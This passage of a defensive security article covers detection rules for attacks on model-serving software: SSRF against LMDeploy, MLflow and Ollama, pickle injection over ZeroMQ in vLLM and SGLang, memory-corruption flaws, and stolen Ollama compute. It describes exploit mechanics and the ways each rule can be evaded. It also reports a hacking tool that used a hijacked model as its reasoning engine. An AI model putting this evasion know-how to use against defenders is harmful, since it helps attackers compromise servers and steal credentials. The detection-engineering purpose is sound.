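alert http any any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"Model server asked to fetch an internal address"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.request_body; content:"|22|image_url|22|"; pcre:"/\x22url\x22\s*:\s*\x22https?:\/\/(localhost|(169\.254|127\.\d+|10\.\d+|192\.168|172\.(1[6-9]|2\d|3[01]))\.\d+)/i"; sid:1000006; rev:1;)
```

`\x22` is a quotation mark. The numbers cover link-local addresses (including the metadata service), the machine itself, and the ranges reserved for private networks. The rule doesn't match if a programmer pastes code containing `"url": "http://localhost"` into a message, because JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a string.

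The rule would have matched five of the attacker's ten requests, including the first. The callback test uses a public domain, requestrepo.com, so it needs a DNS rule like the one for Interactsh. A policy rule could cover the cluster request by flagging any use of `/distserve/` from outside the cluster.

A company that keeps its images on an internal server will get false alarms until it adds an exception. The rule also has several ways to miss an attack:

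- **Encryption.** The sensor can't read the address in an encrypted request.
- **Other ways to write an address.** An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and many programs accept it as a single number or in hexadecimal as well as in the familiar dotted form. IPv6 adds more variants. A longer regular expression can cover some of these, but it's hard to be sure that it covers everything the server's software accepts.
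- **Names.** A public domain name can point to an internal address, and the request contains only the name.
- **Redirects.** A public web server can answer the model server's request by sending it on to an internal address.
- **Long requests.** By default, Suricata inspects only about the first 100 kilobytes of a request body. An image sent as data can fill that by itself, so an address later in the same message goes unchecked unless an administrator raises the limit.

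### MLflow: the address that isn't in the request

In August 2026 attackers used two of these gaps, names and redirects, against MLflow. MLflow can send a notification, called a webhook, to a chosen address when its model registry changes. A test function lets users check that a webhook works.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393* describes an earlier flaw, in which MLflow did not check webhook addresses at all. The developers later added a check, but according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), it covered only the original address. MLflow then looked the name up again before connecting, which left it open to DNS rebinding, as in the browser attack on Ray, and it followed any redirect. The default server didn't require a login for any of this, and the test function returned the response to the requester. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw.

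The attack needs two requests, and neither has to contain an internal address. The first creates a webhook with a public address. The second, to `/api/2.0/mlflow/webhooks/{id}/test`, contains only the webhook's ID. A rule that looks for internal addresses would therefore miss both requests, even if it covered every address format.

The test request is still a recognisable precondition, and few people have a reason to make one:

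```
alert http !$MLFLOW_ADMINS any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"MLflow webhook test from an unlisted address"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/mlflow/webhooks/"; content:"/test"; distance:1; sid:1000007; rev:1;)
```

The rule's path starts at `/mlflow/` because MLflow also serves its functions to its own web pages under a second prefix, `/ajax-api/2.0`. A rule with the full path from the CVE record would miss requests that use that prefix.

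Because MLflow returns what it fetched, a sensor can also look for stolen credentials on their way out:

```
alert http $MLFLOW_SERVERS any -> any any (msg:"Cloud credentials in an MLflow response"; flow:established,to_client; http.response_body; content:"SecretAccessKey"; sid:1000008; rev:1;)
```

`SecretAccessKey` is Amazon's name for the secret part of a set of credentials. This rule works however the attacker wrote or redirected the address, provided the response is unencrypted where the sensor reads it. It covers only Amazon's cloud, and it would raise a false alarm on a stored document that explains how to use the keys. By the time the rule fires, the server has probably already sent the credentials, so the remedy is to revoke them. If Suricata sits directly in the path of the traffic, changing `alert` to `drop` could block the response.

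As with LMDeploy, how quickly attackers exploited the MLflow flaw depends on the date you count from. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites the security company watchTowr as saying that exploitation began within hours of the CVE's assignment. But Cyber Daily reports that the flaw had been public since 2 August and got its CVE number only on 17 August. Companies that upgraded in that fortnight were protected before the reported attacks began, but a company whose vulnerability scanner relies on CVE numbers would have had almost no warning. CISA listed the flaw on 19 August and gave federal agencies two weeks to patch.

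### Looking at the connection the server makes

Checking the server's outgoing connection closes most of the gaps in the request rules, because by then the server has converted the address to its final form, looked up the name and followed the redirect. This rule has to run on the host, since a network sensor usually can't see these connections. A connection to the machine itself never leaves it, and metadata requests don't cross the company's network.

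Sysdig recommends rules for Falco, an open-source tool that monitors what programs do on Linux. One of them, "Contact EC2 Instance Metadata Service From Container", would fire as soon as LMDeploy tried to contact Amazon's metadata address. Sysdig also suggests that model servers log the final IP address of everything they fetch for users.

| Attack or harmless event | Rule on the request | Host rule on the connection |
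|---|---|---|
| Internal address in dotted form | Match | Match |
| Same address in another notation | Missed | Match |
| Public name or redirect that leads inside | Missed | Match |
| Request encrypted at the sensor | Missed | Match |
| Company's own image server at 10.2.3.4 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Model server gets credentials to download weights | No match | False alarm |
| Model server uses Redis on the same machine | No match | False alarm |

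The host column assumes a rule for all internal addresses. Sysdig is too optimistic in writing that such connections "should be zero in normal operation". In the same report, Sysdig notes that model servers often come with Redis for caching, and that many have permission to read models from cloud storage, for which the software commonly gets credentials from the metadata service. An administrator will need to list the expected connections first, after which a new destination or port is a strong signal.

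Amazon's metadata service can also be set to require version 2, IMDSv2, which makes a program obtain a token with a PUT request before it can read anything. LMDeploy's image loader can only send GET requests, so it can't get the token, and the attack on credentials fails. MLflow's webhooks send POST requests, so the setting should stop that attack too. Sysdig calls requiring IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single control against this class of flaw. It doesn't protect Redis, MySQL or anything else on the internal network, which need a firewall that limits the addresses the model server can reach.

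## vLLM and SGLang: pickles sent between inference processes

The rules for Langflow, LMDeploy and MLflow examine HTTP requests. In vLLM, SGLang and several similar programs, some of the processes that run a model together sent each other pickles over the network. Anyone who could connect to the right port could send a malicious pickle and run code on the server.

### Why the processes exchange pickles

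A language model server typically has one process that accepts HTTP requests, a scheduler that groups them into batches, and a worker for each GPU. Python usually runs only one thread at a time within a process, so a single process that did everything would often leave the GPUs idle while it processed text.

Inference processes have to exchange Python objects, such as a batch of requests with all their settings, and many developers use the messaging library ZeroMQ to do it. Its Python version includes `recv_pyobj()`, which receives a message and loads it as a pickle, so developers don't have to design a message format. But ZeroMQ accepts connections without authentication unless the developer adds it.

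### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack called `recv_pyobj()` on a port that other machines could reach. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes the search for similar code that followed, which found nearly the same flaw in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The flaw recurred partly because developers had copied files between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server includes code from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported it.

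The table includes later flaws of the same kind and a flaw in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a data transfer system. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the Mooncake flaw.

| Software | CVE number | Public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-32444 | 2025 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM, older V0 engine | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | The newer V1 engine became the default |
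| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Messages need a keyed checksum (HMAC) |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a data-only format, replaced pickle |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None | November 2025 | Unpatched at that time |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | March 2026 | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | May 2026 | No patch at publication |
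| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | July 2026 | No patch at publication |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | October 2026 | Fixed in 0.5.6 |

LMCache stores intermediate results so that model servers can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in it before a fix was available, but by 16 October OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed 0.5.6 as the first unaffected version.

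SGLang appears three times because it used pickle in many places. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* counted more than 20 calls that load pickles or similar data. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) said in July that the developers had begun moving to msgpack, but that `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, the setting for sending pickles between processes, was still on by default. In December, SGLang's *Environment Variables* did not list that setting. The developers may have removed it, or the documentation may omit it.

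Most of the SGLang flaws affect only servers with certain features turned on. For example, the port for CVE-2026-3059 belongs to the image and video generation module, so a default text-only server doesn't open it. For CVE-2026-7301, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) says the scheduler listens on all network interfaces by default. But Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* says the code defaults to the local machine only, and that every serving example in the official installation guide changes this to all interfaces. Someone who copied an example would expose the port either way.

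### Evidence of exploitation

No well-documented attack has used one of these flaws. Orca had seen none when it published its SGLang findings in March 2026, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) recorded only demonstration code. Rescana's *ShadowMQ Vulnerabilities* (2025) asserts that attackers are exploiting ShadowMQ. It is a doubtful source on this point because it also attributes more than 30 flaws to the pattern, including some in AI coding tools, while Oligo's timeline has four CVE numbers.

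The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes many attacks on honeypots and names programs such as LiteLLM, Langflow and Ollama, but not vLLM or SGLang. A honeypot could record an attack on the ZeroMQ port only if the right SGLang feature were turned on. Few companies have a sensor that could detect such an attack on their own servers.

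### A rule for the ZeroMQ greeting

Every ZeroMQ connection over TCP starts with a greeting in a fixed format. Oligo searched for it and found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. Orca suggests using the same greeting to detect ZeroMQ where it doesn't belong:

```
alert tcp !$INFERENCE_NODES any -> $INFERENCE_NODES any (msg:"ZeroMQ connection from outside the inference cluster"; flow:established,to_server; content:"|FF 00 00 00 00 00 00 00|"; depth:8; content:"|7F|"; offset:9; depth:1; sid:1000009; rev:1;)
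```

`$INFERENCE_NODES` contains the addresses of the model servers. `depth` and `offset` set where the rule looks for the bytes. The rule skips the ninth byte because its value depends on the length of an optional connection name.

This is a policy rule, so it works regardless of what the attacker sends after the greeting. It works even if the two sides then use ZeroMQ's own encryption, because the greeting stays readable. Jupyter notebooks also use ZeroMQ, so a colleague who connects a notebook on a laptop to a GPU machine could trigger it. The rule misses an attacker who has already taken over one of the listed machines.

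### Looking inside the messages

To catch that attacker, a rule has to examine the pickle. Matching the header, which is `80 04` or `80 05` in a pickle from a current version of Python, doesn't help because every normal message has it too. If a server handles 50 requests a second and sends one pickle for each, a rule for the header will raise 4.3 million alerts a day.

The rule therefore has to look for a dangerous import, as the YARA rule for model files does:

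```
alert tcp any any -> $INFERENCE_NODES any (msg:"Pickle that imports the system function"; flow:established; content:"system"; pcre:"/[ci](os|posix|nt)\nsystem\n|\x8C(\x02os|\x05posix|\x02nt)\x94?\x8C\x06system\x94?\x93/"; sid:1000010; rev:1;)
```

The regular expression matches both the text and binary forms of the import. The rule omits `to_server` because the vulnerable worker in the vLLM V0 flaw loaded pickles that arrived over a connection it had opened itself.

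Shortening the pattern to `8C 06` and "system", which is how a pickle stores that six-letter string, can cause false positives. The word "system" is also the standard label for the instructions at the start of a chat, so if the server passes chats between processes as Python objects, the shortened pattern will match nearly all of them.

Even the full pattern can match a user's prompt, such as the two-line list from the YARA section, "macos" and then "system". The binary form can't occur in a prompt this way, because pickles store text as UTF-8, in which a byte such as `8C` or `94` never directly follows an ASCII letter.

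| Message | Greeting from outside | Pickle header | Import of `system` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal request from another worker | No match | False alarm | No match |
| Worker's request with the "macos" list in the prompt | No match | False alarm | False alarm |
| Orca's demonstration, from an outside machine | Match | Match | Match |
| Orca's demonstration, from a hijacked worker | Missed | Match | Match |
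| Pickle that calls `eval`, from a hijacked worker | Missed | Match | Missed |

The last row shows the familiar weakness of import lists. CERT/CC's demonstration for another SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-3989, uses `eval`, so an administrator would have to add that next. PickleScan's history suggests the additions would never end. An allowlist is more realistic here than on a model hub, because workers running the same software exchange the same few kinds of object. Checking captured messages against the allowlist would require a program such as Fickling to parse them.

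The pickle header becomes a much better signal once a server switches to JSON or msgpack, because no legitimate message should then be a pickle. The rule should also require the bytes that usually follow the header, because two or three bytes alone often appear by chance in the numbers that workers exchange. The header doesn't help with TensorRT-LLM, where a checksum shows who sent a message but legitimate messages can still be pickles.

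The header is also useful during a migration. CERT/CC proposed a patch for SGLang that tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed. Orca pointed out that any valid pickle would fail to parse as msgpack and reach the fallback, so the protection came from the patch's other change, which limited the port to the local machine.

### Packets the sensor misses or cannot join

Suricata rejoins split messages before matching, but by default it does so only for the first megabyte of a connection. Workers keep their connections open for days, and a busy connection can pass that limit in seconds. After a restart, Suricata also ignores connections that were already open, again by default. An attacker who opens a new connection is therefore easier to catch than one who sends a pickle over an existing connection.

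The sensor may have no packets to inspect, because SGLang's settings include shared memory for processes on the same machine and RDMA, in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory. RDMA bypasses the operating system's network software, so ordinary packet capture on the host misses it. To inspect RDMA traffic, a company would need to copy it from the switch between its GPU machines and decode it, which is expensive at those link speeds. It makes more sense to block the ZeroMQ ports at a firewall and use the greeting rule to check that the block works. For CVE-2026-3059, the port defaults to one above the HTTP port, so a server on port 30000 would have it on 30001.

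### Encoded objects in web requests

Some serialized objects arrive through the public API. vLLM lets a client send prompt embeddings, the numbers a model normally computes from a prompt's text. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, the client encodes them in base64, and vLLM decodes them and calls `torch.load`. In versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, loading them could crash the server and possibly let the client run code, as NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* records.

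Base64 hides import names from a plain text search, but decoding it would not help the import rule detect the attack. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains that the attack uses a malformed sparse tensor. Sparse tensors save space by listing only nonzero numbers and their positions. PyTorch 2.8.0 had stopped checking those positions by default, so an invalid position made vLLM write outside the intended memory when it expanded the tensor. The file doesn't need to import a dangerous function, and PyTorch's allowlist accepts the function that rebuilds sparse tensors.

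That function's name is a good thing to match, because prompt embeddings are normally dense, with a number in every position:

```
alert http any any -> $INFERENCE_NODES any (msg:"Sparse tensor in vLLM prompt embeddings"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/v1/completions"; http.request_body; content:"|22|prompt_embeds|22|"; pcre:"/cmVidWlsZF9zcGFyc2|YnVpbGRfc3BhcnNl|ZWJ1aWxkX3NwYXJz/"; sid:1000011; rev:1;)
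```

The three strings are the possible base64 forms of "rebuild_sparse", from the function name `_rebuild_sparse_tensor`. Embeddings for a long prompt can take up megabytes, far more than Suricata inspects by default, but PyTorch stores this name near the start of the file. Compression would hide the name. A company that doesn't use prompt embeddings can delete the `pcre` option and alert on any request that contains them.

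SGLang has a similar feature with a different encoding. A client can send a function that adjusts the model's choice of words, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* explains that SGLang receives it as a serialized object written in hexadecimal. In hexadecimal, "system" is `73797374656d`. Legitimate clients also send Python code this way, so it's hard to tell an attack from normal use by its imports. A rule based on a list of permitted clients works better. The feature is off by default, although SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

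### A memory attack with no fixed payload

CVE-2026-22778 affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and can be exploited without a pickle. The attacker first sends a broken image. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, vLLM returned the resulting error to the client, including an address in the server's memory. Operating systems randomise these addresses to make attacks harder, and the leak reduces the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker then sends the URL of a video that exploits a flaw in the JPEG2000 decoder to overwrite part of the server's memory, which gives the attacker control of the server.

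GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default vLLM server has no login, and that one route works even when the administrator has set an API key. Mondoo, a security company that reproduces the advisory, says servers without a video model aren't affected.

A signature for the payload would have little to match. The request contains only the video's address, and the server usually downloads the file over HTTPS. The file's bytes can also vary because, according to the advisory, several areas of memory make suitable targets. The file needs a `cdef` section, which can remap the image's channels, but harmless JPEG2000 files can have one too.

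The first step is easier to detect, because the leaked address appears in a standard Python error message:

```
alert http $INFERENCE_NODES any -> any any (msg:"Memory address in a model server's error message"; flow:established,to_client; http.stat_code; content:!"200"; http.response_body; content:"BytesIO object at 0x"; sid:1000012; rev:1;)
```

The status code condition excludes successful responses. Without it, the rule would fire whenever a programmer asked the model to explain this error. A customer who uploads a damaged photo will still cause a false alarm on a vulnerable server.

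Repeated crashes can also indicate an attack. If each guess has a one in eight chance of succeeding and every wrong guess crashes vLLM, the attacker will crash it seven times on average before succeeding. An image error followed by several crashes deserves immediate investigation, even if the server restarts automatically each time.

As with the ZeroMQ flaws, there is little evidence of attacks. The records for both vLLM flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), list exploitation as "none". Those assessments were made within days of publication, on 24 November 2025 and 3 February 2026, so they don't rule out later attacks.

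### Detecting the shell instead

Attacks that use a pickle over ZeroMQ, a sparse tensor or a corrupt video have almost nothing in common on the network. But after any of these attacks succeeds, the attacker may well start a shell or download a program, and a behavioural rule can detect that without inspecting network traffic.

Hermes Codex, an anonymous security site, published such a rule in the style of Sigma, a format for log searches that other tools can translate into their own query languages. The rule has no exceptions, so it raises an alert whenever a Python process with `vllm.entrypoints` in its command line starts `sh`, `bash`, `curl` or `wget`.

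The idea is sound, but the rule could miss a lot. Administrators now usually start vLLM with `vllm serve`, which doesn't contain `vllm.entrypoints`. The worker processes that receive the pickles also have their own names, such as `VLLM::EngineCore`. On Ubuntu, `sh` is a link to a shell called `dash`, and many monitoring tools record it as `dash`. For the same reason, they may record Python as `python3.12`, which the rule doesn't list.

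This adapted version covers those cases and adds an exception for a compiler:

```
title: Inference process starts a shell or downloader
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: linux
detection:
    server:
        ParentCommandLine|contains:
            - 'vllm'
            - 'sglang'
    child:
        Image|endswith:
            - '/sh'
            - '/dash'
            - '/bash'
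            - '/curl'
            - '/wget'
    compiler:
        CommandLine|contains: '/bin/nvcc '
    condition: server and child and not compiler
```

The exception exists because SGLang compiles some GPU code while it runs. On recent NVIDIA GPUs it does this by default if the DeepGEMM library is present, using NVIDIA's compiler, `nvcc`. Programs often start a compiler through a shell, so the log shows `sh` with `nvcc` in its command line. SGLang also starts `numactl`, which assigns a process to particular processors and memory, and `py-spy`, which records what each process was doing before a crash.

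| New process under the server | Any child process | Shell or downloader | With the compiler exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nvcc`, through a shell | False alarm | False alarm | No match |
| `numactl` or `py-spy`, started directly | False alarm | No match | No match |
| `curl` in a script called `start_vllm.sh` | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Attacker's shell | Match | Match | Match |
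| Attacker's code that stays inside Python | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The exception in this example is too broad for production because it permits any shell command that mentions the compiler's path. An administrator should start the server, record the exact commands it runs and permit only those. They should also check whether the monitoring tool saves a worker's command line before the worker gets its new name. If it does, the rule will have to check the parent's parent.

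Elastic's *First Time Python Spawned a Shell on Host* instead alerts the first time in seven days that Python starts a shell with a command on a particular machine, and it mentions malicious pickles as one possible cause. This avoids a list of exceptions, but an attacker's shell may not count as new if the compiler ran through a shell the day before. Detection.FYI also lists the rule under macOS, while most model servers run Linux. Elastic has a Linux rule for unusual programs started by web servers, *Unusual Child Execution via Web Server*, but its tags on Detection.FYI include "Noise: High".

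Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* flags a compiler as suspicious when its parent process is an AI agent framework such as LangChain. An agent that compiles a program may be following an attacker's instructions, whereas SGLang needs its compiler to run the model efficiently. A single exception for all "AI processes" would therefore hide attacks on the agents.

Datadog's *PyTorch model loaded followed by shell execution* rule would probably miss these attacks because it requires a shell to start shortly after a model loads, and a pickle from another process can arrive weeks later.

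Code that stays inside the Python process, like that in the Cobalt Strike and Mythic pickles, doesn't start a shell. Orca also recommends watching for outgoing connections to unexpected destinations. A worker normally connects only to other workers and perhaps to a model store, so its list of permitted destinations can be short. A front-end process that fetches images from URLs in users' requests needs a separate list.

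## Ollama: telling abuse from ordinary use

The behavioural rules for vLLM and SGLang depend on an intruder making the server do something unusual, such as start a shell. Someone who steals computing time from an Ollama server only sends prompts to its models, as ordinary users do.

According to its documentation, Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, which only programs on the same machine can reach. To share the server, administrators change the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting, often to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network interface. Ollama has no login of its own, so anyone on the internet can then use, download, copy, create or delete models unless a firewall blocks the port.

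*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera, gives Ollama's default listening address as 0.0.0.0. This is true of Ollama's official Docker image, which Cyera may have had in mind, but not of an ordinary installation.

### How many servers are open

Published counts of exposed servers differ by a factor of almost 40:

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyera, May 2026 | Exposed Ollama servers, with no method given | About 300,000 |
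| SentinelLABS and Censys | Every Ollama host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | The hosts that kept reappearing | About 23,000 |
| Mysterium VPN, September 2026 | Exposed endpoints of all kinds of AI software | 36,769 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The second and third rows come from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet scanning company Censys. SentinelLABS and Censys saw 36% of the hosts only once. More than half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. Home IP addresses change, so the total may count one machine several times.

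*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported the Mysterium VPN figure and found that only 2% of those endpoints prompted for a login over HTTP. The Rapid7 figure comes from *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Even the 23,000 persistent hosts are three times as many as Rapid7 found. A real drop in exposure seems unlikely, because *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported growth of more than 60% over nine months for AI tools in general. More likely, the surveys used different methods to find servers and different criteria for counting them as open.

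### Why stolen computing time is hard to sign

This is a request for an answer from a model:

```
POST /api/generate HTTP/1.1
Host: ollama.example.internal:11434
Content-Type: application/json

{"model": "mistral:7b", "prompt": "List the usernames in this file: ..."}
```

A colleague tidying up old configuration files might send this request, and so might an attacker who has just stolen one. The method, path and fields are the same in both cases, and the server does the same work.

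*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Sysdig observed someone using an exposed Ollama server as the reasoning engine for an automated hacking tool. The tool identified the software on a target, matched it with known vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and chose the next step, querying the model for a decision at each stage. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool returned two days later from three other addresses.

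Sysdig learned all this because the tool sent its full instructions with every request. The instructions gave the model a narrow role, usually as a tester with permission to attack the target, and specified a strict format for its answer. The stage that ran most often, well over a hundred times, extracted passwords from files. Over the first day the developer added new stages and rewrote old ones.

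Every target was on a private network, and most appeared to be practice applications the developer had set up. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose. The only clear victim was the server's owner, who would have noticed just a busy machine and an open port.

To check whether an exploit had worked, the tool ran `echo VAPTb3gin; id; echo VAPTfin` on the target and looked for the two distinctive markers around the output. A rule for `VAPTb3gin` would match requests that contain this command but miss the password stage, whose published instructions don't mention the markers. It would also raise a false alarm if an analyst pasted Clark's report into a chat and asked for a summary. The developer could change the marker in seconds, and was already rewriting other instructions several times a day.

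Clark also recommends watching for prompts that demand structured output. Many ordinary programs send such prompts because they need answers they can parse, so on most servers the prompts would be a poor reason for an alert.

The model names are a better clue. The tool requested at least seven models, including `gpt-4o-mini` and `claude-3-5-sonnet`, commercial models that Ollama can't run. An administrator could search the access log for clients that repeatedly get a "not found" error from `/api/generate` or `/api/chat`. A colleague's program configured with an old model name would also match, but the outdated name is worth fixing anyway.

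### Elastic's rule for outside connections

If the content of a request doesn't distinguish a thief from a colleague, the source address still might. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, which Elastic created on 9 January 2026, applies four tests to the host's record of network connections:

- The machine accepted a connection.
- The program that accepted it was `ollama` or `ollama.exe`.
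- The connection was to port 11434.
- The source address was outside ten listed ranges, which cover the machine itself, private networks and similar special uses.

The rule runs every five minutes. Elastic rates it medium severity, with a risk score of 47 out of 100, and lists three sources of false positives: internal networks that use addresses outside the ten ranges, as some universities do; load balancers or proxies with public addresses; and colleagues who connect through a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. An administrator can add such addresses to the exceptions.

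This is a policy rule, because it tests whether the connection should exist. It produces the same alert for a harmless scan, unauthorized GPU use and a colleague working from a hotel. That is enough for a server that should be internal, since the remedy in each case is to close the port. The current version is tagged "Noise: Low", which is plausible for such servers, but the rule would fire constantly on a server that is public on purpose.

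The rule can also fail to alert on an exposed server if a proxy on the same machine forwards requests without checking who sent them, because those requests reach Ollama from 127.0.0.1. It also misses servers that have moved to another port and abuse from a hijacked office computer.

### Counting requests

Splunk's rule for excessive requests instead flags any client that sends more than 120 requests in five minutes. Splunk left the rule off by default. Batch jobs, automated software tests, monitoring tools and load tests can exceed the threshold, as can an office whose requests come from one shared address.

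Most of the abuse researchers have described would stay below it. Clark writes that the hacking tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack. Even 1,000 calls spread over eight and a half hours would average about ten per five minutes. GreyNoise recorded another campaign in which two addresses tested 73 or more model endpoints on its honeypots. The busier address made 49,955 sessions in 11 days, or about 16 per five minutes across all the honeypots it visited. Short bursts could have been faster, but an attacker can avoid bursts by spreading requests out.

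Lowering the threshold to ten would catch more of this traffic, but it would also flag colleagues whose code editors request suggestions every few seconds. Adding up each client's response times, which are in the same log, may be more useful. One long answer can occupy a GPU for longer than a hundred short ones, so total response time is a closer measure of the GPU time a thief takes. A new, legitimate batch job would still stand out as much as a new thief.

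Splunk's *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage* is meant to detect repeated requests for model details, such as configurations and system prompts, but the published search would mainly find long answers. It doesn't filter for the paths named in the rule's description, and it keeps only requests that took more than 55 seconds. A request for a model's details normally takes a fraction of a second. Splunk marks the rule as experimental, and its automated tests are failing.

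### Using models and managing them

Most people who use a shared Ollama server only need answers. A few need to install or change models, and Ollama has separate paths for those jobs. A rule can therefore treat them differently:

```
alert http !$OLLAMA_ADMINS any -> $OLLAMA_SERVERS any (msg:"Ollama model management from an unlisted address"; flow:established,to_server; http.uri; content:"/api/"; startswith; pcre:"/^\/api\/(pull|push|create|copy|delete|blobs)\b/"; sid:1000013; rev:1;)
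```

Several normal activities would trigger the rule. A deployment script may pull its models each time it starts, and a web interface for Ollama may let users download models from a menu. The command `ollama run` also downloads a missing model automatically, so a colleague who points it at the shared server could cause an alert without meaning to manage models. A small team can list these sources. If every developer installs models on the server, the rule is useful only as a log.

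It will not detect theft of computing time, because `/api/generate` isn't on the list. But two kinds of attack on Ollama need the management paths, and their requests also differ from ordinary use.

### Model pulls that call home

From October 2025 to January 2026, GreyNoise's honeypots recorded a campaign that tried to use Ollama for SSRF, which attackers have also used against LMDeploy and MLflow. The campaign's requests to pull a model contained a callback domain, like those in the ShadowRay attacks, instead of the usual model name.

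Activity peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. That figure may include sessions that didn't target Ollama, because the same campaign also tried to abuse webhooks for the text-message service Twilio. The attackers' addresses together averaged about three sessions every five minutes, so Splunk's threshold would not have helped.

The 62 source addresses were in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks shared one JA4H fingerprint, a summary of how a program composes its web requests. GreyNoise published only the first part, `po11nn060000`, which describes a POST request over HTTP/1.1 with six headers, no cookie, no referring page and no language preference. Many ordinary programs send requests like that, so a defender needs the rest before using the fingerprint in a rule.

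Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports a few dozen similar requests from March and April 2026. Their bodies had this form:

```
{"name": "http://<random>.oast.pro/rogue/<token>", "insecure": true}
```

The `insecure` option allows a connection without encryption. Zenity Labs recommends matching requests that combine it with a web address in the name, and considers that combination illegitimate. But the option exists for people developing their own model library, and a few of them will send the same combination. The underlying flaw is CVE-2026-5530, for which Zenity Labs found no patch.

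GreyNoise thought the campaign it observed was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs suspected something worse, because other companies had flagged the source addresses as malicious and one was a Tor exit node. This is weak evidence, since anyone can send traffic through Tor and researchers' scanners also get flagged. Neither company saw the attackers go beyond testing.

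### CVE-2026-7482 and the name of the stolen model

The other attack, which Cyera named Bleeding Llama, steals the contents of Ollama's memory. It begins with a GGUF file that declares more weights than it contains. When Ollama converts the file to another number format, it reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in memory into the new model. That can include other users' prompts, system prompts and API keys. The attacker then tells Ollama to push the model to a server they control.

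The flaw affects versions before 0.17.1, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). As with the MLflow flaw, the CVE number came after the fix. Ollama's developers shared the fix with Cyera on 25 February 2026, and the number came on 28 April.

A byte signature for a malicious GGUF file has little to match, because each part of the file is valid by itself. In *Bleeding Llama*, Suiche (2026) published a checker, written by an AI agent, that calculates each tensor's size from its declared dimensions and compares it with the space left in the file. For example, if a tensor declares 4,096 weights of two bytes each, it needs 8,192 bytes, and if the file has only 256 left, the other 7,936 would come from memory. The agent's sample report uses these numbers for a file of 5,248 bytes, but its own formula gives 4,736 available bytes, not 256. The file is malicious either way, but the tool should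 be tested before anyone relies on it. A YARA condition can do arithmetic too, but the dimensions are at a different place in each GGUF file, so a parser is more practical.

The requests are easier to recognise. The attack uses three, to upload the file, create the model and push it. A developer who publishes a customised model makes the same three calls in the same order. The difference is in the model's name, which Cyera set to the web address of the receiving server. One rule can therefore cover both this attack and the SSRF campaign:

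```
alert http any any -> $OLLAMA_SERVERS any (msg:"Ollama model name is a web or IP address"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/api/"; startswith; pcre:"/^\/api\/(pull|push|create)\b/"; http.request_body; pcre:"/\x22(name|model)\x22\s*:\s*\x22(https?:\/\/|\d+\.\d+\.\d+\.\d+)/i"; sid:1000014; rev:1;)
```

The rule includes the IP address because the `http://` is optional. A company with its own model library will need an exception, and someone who pastes a model's address from a browser will cause a false alarm. The rule misses model names that start with an ordinary domain. Flagging all of those would also flag ordinary downloads from Hugging Face, which use names that start with `hf.co/`.

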